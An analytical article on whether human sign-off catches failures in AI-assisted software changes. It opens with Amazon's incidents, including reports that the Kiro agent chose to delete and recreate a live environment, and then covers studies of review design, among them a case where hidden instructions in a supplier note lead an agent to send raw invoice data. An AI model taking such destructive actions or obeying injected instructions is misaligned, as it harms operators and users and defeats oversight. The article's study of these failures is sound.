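The December disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in a region of mainland China. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work on the problem without intervening, and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

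Amazon acknowledges a disruption, which it calls brief, but blames "user error". It says somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that a person or program uses when working on a system. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that this was not "an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also says the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

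These accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Financial Times had already included the "user error" explanation in its story, and Amazon did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that any tool with that role could have done the same damage, but an engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair first. If the newspaper's sources are right, the broad role allowed the deletion and the agent chose to carry it out, so neither "user error" nor "AI error" is a complete explanation.

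It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. The spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, but that doesn't establish whether the default was on that day. Either someone approved a step that destroyed a live system, or an engineer had switched the default off and Kiro didn't request approval. The employee's remark about not intervening suggests that it was off. A role with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion in either case.

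The Financial Times reported a second, earlier incident involving an AI tool, which Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* links to Amazon Q Developer, the company's AI coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The denial was therefore about which part of the company was affected and didn't address what the AI tool did. The much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which took down Reddit and Fortnite, was a separate event. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* attributes it to an error in the system that translates web addresses.

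After the December disruption, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. These details affect how well the review works. If a colleague reviews a role before anyone uses it, she has a good chance of noticing that a role for repairing a spending dashboard also allows somebody to delete it. If she has to approve every use of the role, she may soon approve by habit. And if she doesn't know that the engineer will pass the access on to an agent, she will consider only the risk of the engineer using it.

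### A bad week for the retail site

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's website and app failed for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* that shoppers could not check out, open their account information or see prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous code deployment. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider's reporting, says Amazon lost orders on both 2 and 5 March and links one of the outages to Amazon Q.

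Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently". He used a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to examine the causes. Techzine reports that attendance, normally optional, was compulsory that week. Amazon described the meeting as part of normal business.

The internal documents give AI a larger role than Amazon does in public. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and associated it with changes engineers had made with generative AI's help. The Financial Times viewed two versions of a document for the meeting. The first named such changes as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. They might have removed it because it was embarrassing, or because engineers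 had investigated the claim and found it wrong. But Treadwell acknowledged, in a note that CNBC obtained, that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI.

Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have, which is a problem whatever the source of the advice.

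An AI-assisted change doesn't have to contain AI-written code. An engineer might ask an assistant how to change a setting and then type the change herself. Amazon can therefore deny that AI-written code was involved without contradicting documents about AI-assisted changes. The incident counts may not conflict either, because Amazon was describing a few outages within about a week and the deleted line covered several months. Settling the question would require reviewing the incident reports since the third quarter of 2025, which Amazon has not published.

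### The engineer who followed the wiki

In the wiki case, by Amazon's account, the software gave advice and the engineer acted on it, so a person already stood between the tool and the live system, and this was not an agent acting faster than anyone could check. When the story broke, a spokesperson said that "an agent" had inferred the advice, in a statement quoted in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*. Amazon's post now uses "an AI tool" instead, but the engineer's role is the same in both versions.

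The engineer could have declined to follow the advice, and nothing in the public accounts suggests a lack of skill or time. The missing condition for meaningful review was probably independent information. Imagine that the wiki gave instructions for restarting a pricing service, written before the team split the service in two. An engineer who opened the page might notice that nobody had edited it for three years, or find a colleague's comment underneath warning that the steps no longer worked. An assistant that turns the page into a neat paragraph of instructions can leave out both clues. (The example is invented, since Amazon has not described the advice.)

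This was automation bias only if the engineer had evidence against the advice, and Amazon does not say whether the engineer had any. If the assistant's account of the procedure was the only one the engineer had, following it was an ordinary mistake of trusting the wrong source.

Adding another approver would help only if that person knew the procedure had changed, because someone who checked the instructions against the same wiki would find no error. Correcting the wiki would keep the same advice from misleading anyone else, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. At an AWS conference in December 2026, Neha Rungta, the company's director of applied science, similarly urged developers to give agents reliable facts, as well as to contain them and verify what they propose to do, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding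 Project C2*.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. This is the best-known part of the story, but also the least certain. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Other outlets repeated the claim, but with important differences. Fortune (2026) describes an email in which Treadwell reportedly planned to use the 10 March meeting to introduce the requirement, among other guardrails. PC Gamer says it was in the briefing note for the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Techzine present it as already in force. All of them rely on the Financial Times, so their agreement adds no independent support. Amazon also says the newspaper corrected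 some of its first claims, but doesn't specify which.

Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or rewrote. Or Amazon may have tightened review for every change to certain systems, whether or not engineers used AI, in which case it could truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI tools. The measures that Business Insider reported fit the second explanation well. Until someone publishes the rule or an engineer describes working under it, the senior sign-off is best treated as a reported plan.

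Such a rule would have been awkward to apply. Amazon's engineers already reviewed one another's code, so the rule would only have added the requirement that a more senior engineer review "AI-assisted" changes. Someone would have had to decide whether asking an assistant one question made a change AI-assisted, and engineers in a hurry would have had a reason not to mention the assistant. If the engineer who followed the wiki advice was senior, the rule would not have applied to that case.

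### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

A 90-day "code safety reset" is better documented. Business Insider reported it from internal documents. According to NDTV's summary, it covered 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that directly affect shoppers. These include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Engineers had to get two reviews of a change before deploying it and record the change in a documentation and approval tool. The reset also included automated checks.

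Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Software companies normally try to remove friction, meaning the delays and extra steps between writing a change and releasing it. He was putting some back, but only for the systems where a mistake would hurt customers most, and only while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards.

Some of the measures can help even if reviewers catch no errors. An engineer who has to write down what a change does and how to reverse it may find her own mistake before anyone else reads the form. Automated checks need no reviewer, though they catch only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for. If the delay leads engineers to release fewer changes, they will probably cause fewer outages, even if reviewers approve everything.

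The table compares each incident with the checks that Amazon reportedly added afterwards. The answers are judgements based on public accounts that give few details. Amazon's post does not identify which outage the wiki advice caused, so the last two rows could overlap.

| Incident | Peer review of production access | Two reviews and documented approval | Automated checks | What a reviewer needed to know |
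|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes, if the peer compared the role with the task | Only if the agent had to submit the deletion for review | Yes, if a rule blocked deletion of live systems | That the role allowed deletion and the system was live |
| Wiki advice, March 2026 | Unlikely, if the engineer needed the access anyway | Possibly | Only if a test covered this mistake | That the wiki was out of date |
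| Six-hour outage, 5 March 2026 | Unlikely, since the reported cause was faulty code | Possibly | Possibly, if a test reproduced the fault | What was wrong with the code, which Amazon has not explained |

Peer review of access closely fits the Cost Explorer case, because the role's permissions were wrong before Kiro acted. The two reviews would have helped much less there, because an agent that deletes an environment directly may never produce a code change for anyone to read. In the retail cases, reviewers would have had a change to examine, but they would have needed knowledge that the change might not contain.

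A second review also doubles the time spent reviewing. Suppose a team of eight engineers makes ten changes a day and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing each change once takes five of the team's 64 daily working hours, and reviewing it twice takes ten. Most teams could manage that for three months. But Roytburg notes that Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the totals do not show how many potential reviewers left. But engineers who spend more time on urgent incidents have less time for careful second reviews.

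### After the ninety days

If the reset began around the meeting on 10 March, it would have ended in early June. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it kept the rules, changed them or let them lapse. No outage figures for the 335 systems seem to be public.

We can learn little about the checks from the later outages that made the news. In May, while the reset was presumably still running, an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia overheated and some shoppers had trouble placing orders. International Business Times' *Is Amazon Down Now?* describes the cause as environmental, and reviewing code changes would not have prevented the overheating. On Black Friday, 27 November, one outage tracker counted 1,452 complaints about Amazon in an hour, compared with the usual 62, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?*. Amazon had not given a cause that morning,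 and such trackers count users' reports without establishing what went wrong.

Even a long quiet period after March would have been weak evidence that the checks worked. Amazon introduced them after an exceptionally bad week, and a typical week would have looked better whatever Amazon did. A more useful measure would be the number of serious outages per 1,000 changes before, during and after the reset, which would separate the effect of better review from that of releasing fewer changes. Amazon could also compare the 335 systems with similar ones that the reset did not cover.

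Elsewhere in the company, executives continued to praise speed. In April, AWS's UK chief, Alison Kay, described how six engineers had rebuilt part of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, in 76 days. She said she would once have expected the job to take 40 engineers a year, which is about 32 times as much labour. Kiro agents wrote, tested and deployed code around the clock, she said, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*. AWS was outside the retail reset, but it had its own rule on peer review for production access. Kay may have meant deployments to a test system. If the overnight deployments reached live systems, either someone was awake to review them or the rule covers the granting of access and not each use of it.

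In October, Amazon's senior engineers published new guidance on the developer's job. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo telling staff that AI will be central to software engineering, but that Amazon should judge engineers by long-term results. The memo calls counts of AI use and code changes "deeply flawed" measures, but also says they have correlated well with the results that matter.

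Judging engineers by results for customers could make human review easier or harder. An engineer whose manager counts her code changes wants quick approvals, and a colleague who refuses one denies her credit. Judging both of them by results for customers should give the reviewer more power to refuse. But a late release is much easier to see in those results than an outage that never happened. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports the new guidance alongside the work of an AWS team called Velocity Labs, which took an AI model from concept to public release in under a week.

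By December some teams were releasing code far more often. Martin Beeby of AWS told the company's conference that teams which reorganised their work around agents slowed down at first but later reached a median fourfold improvement, and that dozens of teams were releasing code at least ten times faster than in 2025. MarketBeat notes that he gave no further details of the study. His figures cover how often changes reached customers but don't show how often those changes broke something. If the invented team of eight released ten times as many changes, reviewing each one twice for half an hour would take 100 hours a day, and the team has only 64 working hours. One option is to have software do some of the checking.

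At the same conference, Amazon previewed Project C2, in which agents write a formal description of what a piece of code should do, look for ways the code departs from it, and then write tests to prove each bug is real. AWS says the tool found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 widely used open-source databases and storage systems. A new version of its Amplify service includes gradual rollout and a way to reverse releases. Both tools fit Brandwine's view that software should do more of the checking, and a gradual rollout might have limited the six-hour outage. Project C2 would not have prevented the engineer's mistake involving the outdated wiki, because as far as anyone has said, that mistake was not a bug in the code.

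The evidence that retailers are restoring human review after failures by agents comes only from Amazon, though headlines about humans going "back in the loop" can suggest a general trend. Roytburg compares Amazon with two other companies, Block and Salesforce. Neither is a retailer, and both had cut staff while expecting AI to do more of the work. Other retailers may have tightened their checks without announcing it, as Amazon might have done if nobody had leaked its documents.

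## Whether a second person's sign-off prevents failures

Amazon hasn't published the failure rates needed to tell whether its extra reviews worked. But software teams used sign-off long before they had AI agents, and researchers have studied what reviewers find. There is also weaker evidence on whether organisations with stricter approval have fewer failures.

### What reviewers find in code

In the 1970s, code review was a long meeting in which a group read a program line by line. Today, a reviewer usually works alone, reads only the changed lines, and leaves comments for the author. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this lighter kind of review at Microsoft. They watched 17 employees review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject.

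Programmers most often named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only 78 of the review comments (14%) were about defects. More than twice as many suggested improvements such as clearer or shorter code. Most of the 78 pointed out small slips in logic, such as a case the author had forgotten, and five were about security. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

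These figures suggest that reviewers mostly catch mistakes they can recognise from the changed lines alone, and seldom catch deeper design problems. The figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the defects that reviewers missed. The sample also includes only discussions with at least two comments, so it leaves out every review in which somebody approved the change without commenting.

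Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to how well reviewers understand the code and the change. Reviewers said the hardest part was working out why the author had made the change. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which respondents described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. Requiring review by a more senior engineer may therefore achieve little if that engineer has never worked on that part of the system.

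*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. These contributors probably know the code least, so they have the most to gain from a reviewer who knows it well.

### A million lines in eleven days

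Even a reviewer who knows the code needs time to read it. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the work took 11 days, so Claude translated about 48,700 lines a day. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, keeping up would take about 122 hours of reading a day, or about 15 people working eight hours each.

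The new code was also longer than the old. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the final change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at the same pace would take 229 hours of work a day, or about 29 full-time readers. Checking a translation properly also means reading the original.

Sumner relied on three other checks. At least two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, seeing the changed code but not the author's reasoning, with instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that looked plausible and compiled, but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. He also checked that the Claude reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" himself alongside the original. He merged the change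 once every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all since fixed. One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the line, but Rust removes it from the version users receive, so a feature worked in the developers' test version but failed for users. A human reviewer comparing the two files could easily have missed the bug too.

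This is a good result for a change of that size, but Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and users may not have found all the faults yet. The task also suited automated checking unusually well, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests already existed. A team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with and may have to write the tests at the same time as the code.

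At 400 lines an hour, a person would have needed about 2,500 hours to read the million new lines, or roughly a year and a half of one engineer's time. Sumner estimates that doing the translation by hand would have taken three engineers a year. Bun could have had a person read every new line and still saved about half the labour, but it would not have finished in 11 days.

### When output doubles and review thins

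*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a less extreme case. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in completed code changes, within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The main comparisons use the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months.

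The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company had also grown, so total volume more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
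| Changes reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Changes eventually accepted | 91% | 85% |

About half of all changes got a human approval with no comment, and that share barely changed. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while the number of changes she commented on stayed at about three a month, so most of her additional reviews left no sign of scrutiny. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful read that found nothing wrong.

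The share of the company's changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen a lot if careful human review had been the main thing keeping bad code out. He and colleagues also found that developers weren't disproportionately likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix. These findings are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a company which lets agents write code faster than people can review it will soon be overwhelmed by failures. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps the human comments had never prevented many serious faults, but the data don't show which.

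Reverts are also a narrow measure of failure. Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they won't revert a change because of a security hole they haven't noticed. Reverts also miss code that works today but may be hard to maintain in two years, and the study had no records of outages. Bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated 2.6 times, faster than changes in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

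The number of reverted changes can also rise while the share reverted falls. Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them, or 20. If it then releases 3,000 and reverts 1.8%, customers are exposed to 54 bad changes instead of 20. The same pattern was milder at this company, where reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times.

The company paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most, so other companies may do worse. Review also hasn't declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by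 contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. For heavily automated contributors, which the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% before agents were in use to below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

### Approval from outside the team

The second person may be a colleague who works on the same code, but many large organisations also require approval from someone further from the work, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that decides which changes may go live. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied this kind of approval through large surveys. It asks respondents how their organisation approves changes and how well its software performs, then looks for statistical relationships between the answers. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and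 Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of work and responses from more than 31,000 professionals.

An earlier book from the same programme found that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The book called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says the later research also found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests, and warns against adding heavier approval after outages.

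The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the book's verdict suggests. Organisations with fragile systems have more reason to require outside approval. A bank's changes might fail 8% of the time without a board and 5% with one, while changes at a start-up with no board also fail 5% of the time. A survey would find no difference between the two, although the bank's board prevents three of every eight failures. Companies also add approval in response to failures, as Amazon did, which could make approval look useless or even harmful. Respondents may also not know their exact failure rate.

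DORA's results still count against the claim that outside approval clearly works, because a large effect should have been visible somewhere in so much data. They are less relevant to a rule that requires two reviews from colleagues, since DORA recommends peer review. A senior engineer's sign-off could be either peer review or outside approval, depending on whether she works on the code or only has authority over it.

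The records of British banks and other financial firms provide more direct evidence. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* found that firms still relied heavily on manual review and testing. Out-Law News reports that 1.6% of the changes the FCA examined from 2019 caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes, and that some boards had never rejected one.

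Since only about 4% of major changes caused trouble, even a perfect board would have approved roughly 96% of them. But a board that never refuses anything can at best have prevented failures indirectly, for example because teams fixed their plans before the meeting. The review also contains some evidence for formal controls. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had more successful changes. Those arrangements cover much more than approval boards, though, and a firm that has kept the same ones for years may simply be more stable and better run.

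### How two checkers can rely on each other

Adding a reviewer sounds as if it must reduce errors, but that depends on how the people behave once they know about each other. Hospitals face the same issue when they ask two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either nurse working alone would miss 20% of wrong doses. If their checks are independent, both miss the same wrong dose only 4% of the time:

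chance that both miss = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

However, each nurse may take less care because she knows the other is also checking. If each now misses 40% of errors, the pair misses 16%, and the hospital has doubled its checking time to do slightly better than one careful nurse, who misses about 20%. If each misses more than about 45%, the pair does worse than that nurse alone.

The checks may not be independent either. If the first nurse works out the dose and asks "five millilitres, yes?", her colleague hears the answer before doing the sum and may just agree. If both take the patient's weight from the same incorrect chart, they can calculate correctly and still approve the wrong dose. In the worst case, the second check catches nothing the first missed, so the patient is no safer than with one check, and less safe if the first nurse took less care because she expected a second check.

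Code review offers even more opportunities for this, especially where a rule requires two reviews, as Amazon's 90-day reset did. A developer may submit an agent's work without reading it closely because a colleague will review it. The colleague may in turn rely on the developer to have read it, on the tests to cover the risky parts and on an AI reviewer to have looked for bugs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human comments became rarer as AI reviews became common, which is consistent with people relying on the AI. But reviewers also had twice the work, and a shortage of time could explain the decline on its own.

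### Errors, delay and care

A sign-off rule can catch errors, slow a team down so that it makes fewer changes, or make authors more careful because someone will look at their work. The evidence for these effects varies widely.

Of the ways a second person's sign-off might prevent failures, catching errors has the most direct evidence. Reviewers at Microsoft found defects, mostly small ones, and they found subtler ones in code they knew. The studies don't show what share of defects they caught, or how many of those would have caused a failure if they had gone live.

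There is good evidence that approval slows delivery, but slower delivery prevents failures only if the team makes fewer changes. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with a 1.6% chance of causing an incident. On average, 1.6 of them will cause one, whether the team releases them one at a time or in ten batches of ten. Batching makes a fault harder to trace, since engineers have to search through ten changes instead of one. DORA found that heavy approval tends to produce larger, less frequent releases, which it associates with more failures.

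People may also find a way around the delay. At He and colleagues' company, the slowest tenth of accepted changes that got a commented human review took at least 114 hours at the worst point and at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. Overall waiting times recovered only because fewer changes went through that kind of review. A company that mainly wants the delay could cap the number of changes it releases each day. This would take no reviewing time and, unlike a sign-off, would be an open limit on speed.

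There is little evidence beyond opinion that people take more care over a change when they know a colleague will review it. A manager at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to colleagues raises its standard, and that "the process is even more important than the result". This is plausible, since few people want to embarrass themselves in front of a colleague. In the FCA's figures, emergency changes, which firms usually rush, caused incidents slightly less often than changes in general (1.5% against 1.6%). The FCA suggested that firms may have been more alert to the risk. If so, care can partly make up for a shorter approval process, but a difference of 0.1 percentage points is weak evidence for this.

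It is also unclear who would be more careful under a sign-off rule when an agent writes the code. A bad review won't embarrass the agent, although its instructions can require more thorough testing. The developer who submits the code may be embarrassed, but only if colleagues treat the code as hers. If they excuse a fault because "the AI wrote that part", the rule gives her little extra reason to read the code before submitting it.

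### Measuring a sign-off rule

A company could test its sign-off rule by comparing failure rates before and after the rule takes effect, both in teams that adopt it and in teams that don't. Without the second group, the company could mistake the usual recovery after a bad period for an effect of the rule. If incidents fall from 2.0% to 1.5% of changes in teams with the rule, and from 2.0% to 1.8% in teams without it, the best estimate of the rule's effect is a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, not 0.5. Choosing the teams at random would prevent managers from applying the rule only to the most troubled ones.

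The test needs many changes because most cause no trouble. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.6% to 1.2%, a company would need about 13,500 changes in each group, and somewhat more if faults cluster within teams. A team making ten changes a day would need more than five years. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 changes a month, so it could have finished in roughly four months. Counting incidents per month as well as per change would show whether the rule works mainly by reducing the number of changes.

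With more teams, the company could also learn why the rule works. One group's changes could wait a day before release, with nobody reading them. Developers in a second group could write explanations of their changes for a reviewer who, unknown to them, examines only a few. A third group could get a full review of every change. If waiting a day prevented as many incidents as a full review, the reviewers' time would be better spent elsewhere. If full review did much better than both, the company would have direct evidence that the second person was catching errors.

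## Whether review can be designed so that people catch more

If a company's reviewers miss most harmful requests, they may have reached a limit of human attention, in which case better screens and schedules would change little. Or their job may be badly designed, which the company can fix. Mitchell and colleagues collect more than twenty remedies from research on automation, cognition and software design, but researchers have tried only a few of them on people who review agents.

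### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer requests. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulated this in June 2026. The reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* is perfect for the first C requests. She then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, until she reaches a floor of 20%:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, load − C))

Here r is the chance that she stops a harmful action, and load is the number of requests so far (not the review load defined earlier). If C is 25, r is 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

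Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, and software gave each a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without approval. If the reviewer never made mistakes and a missed catastrophe counted as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. When the reviewer could tire, asking about fewer actions worked better. With C at 25, 57% of harmful actions got through when the reviewer received every request, compared with 42% at the best setting, which sent the reviewer 64% of requests.

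These results come from a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers. If reviewers only get worse as they tire, sending them fewer requests will almost inevitably improve their performance, as long as the software is reasonably good at choosing which requests to send. The 64% figure is also not a suitable target for a real company, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, whereas most actions a working agent proposes are harmless.

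The formula also gives a reason to hire more people, since it predicts that five fresh reviewers with 25 requests each would stop every harmful action. But it assumes that fresh reviewers catch every harmful action, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Without fatigue, people like them would still approve most dangerous commands.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people catch more overreach when they see fewer prompts. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group reviewed all 18 actions and allowed 40.3% of the seven that overreached. A second group reviewed only ten,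 because a model had already allowed eight harmless ones. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but still allowed 46.1% of the overreach.

A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to prompts. They received 10.9 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. This figure leaves out people who had chosen "never" and so got no prompt. When we also count what the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of the overreach still went ahead. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are weaker than the one between the first two groups.

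These results don't contradict Turan's model, because nobody answered more than 18 prompts and the simulated reviewer starts to tire after 25. But they are evidence against the idea that people become more discerning as soon as software removes the harmless requests. Overreach made up 39% of the first group's prompts and 70% of the second's, yet the second group caught no more of it. Removing harmless requests might help more where harmful ones start out rare. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of the first group allowed a call to the airport that nobody had requested.

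### Giving reviewers facts that the agent didn't supply

Sometimes even an attentive reviewer can't tell from an approval prompt that anything is wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

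Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
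| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the summary includes two facts: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether this breaks the user's instructions. In the proposed system, the facts come from a recorder that captures the agent's actual commands and does not rely on the agent's own account of them.

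This study is the best evidence that weak review is partly a fault of design. People with the shortest description refused 45% of the unsafe requests, and people with the summary refused 76%. Most of that gain came from giving people the facts at all, rather than from summarizing them. After statistical adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so its benefit over the log is uncertain. The summary made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the summary, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people would probably miss more if unsafe requests were rare.

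Reading the extra information takes time. At 120 requests an hour, a reviewer who needs 16.3 seconds for each has a review load of about 0.5. At 33.2 seconds each, the load is 1.1, and she can no longer keep up. So a company that gives its reviewers better information may also have to send them fewer requests.

If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the rates in the table still apply, replacing the short description with the summary would stop one more unsafe action for roughly every 3,200 requests. Reviewing those requests would take an extra 15 hours, and reviewers would refuse about 190 more safe ones. As with plain prompts, the summary is worth using only for actions that could do serious damage.

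The summary also depends on complete records. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 51 when some records were missing. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer, and they haven't tested whether people would notice the error. They also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also raised their false confidence.

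The trial runs in *Shall We Approve?* are another source of independent information. Each produces a report about 99% smaller than the raw record of the command's activity, short enough to consider showing to a person. But in that design an AI model reads the report, so the results don't show how well people would use it. The paper also describes YoloFS, a system in which the agent works on a staging copy of the files and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they become permanent.

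### Judging the plan, or judging before the agent answers

Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger decision that is easier to understand. Some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also wrote the plan with the agent or gave it part of the solution to build on. People reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. But an approved plan offers little protection if the agent can depart from it without asking. A company could give the agent access only to the files and commands in the plan, so that any departure triggers a new request. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, but this proposal is untested.

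People also accept bad plans. One possible remedy is cognitive forcing, in which software makes people think about a decision before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). People in that experiment relied less on bad AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong than when they were given the usual explanation of the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same experiment when they recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.

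Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on people reviewing AI-written plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

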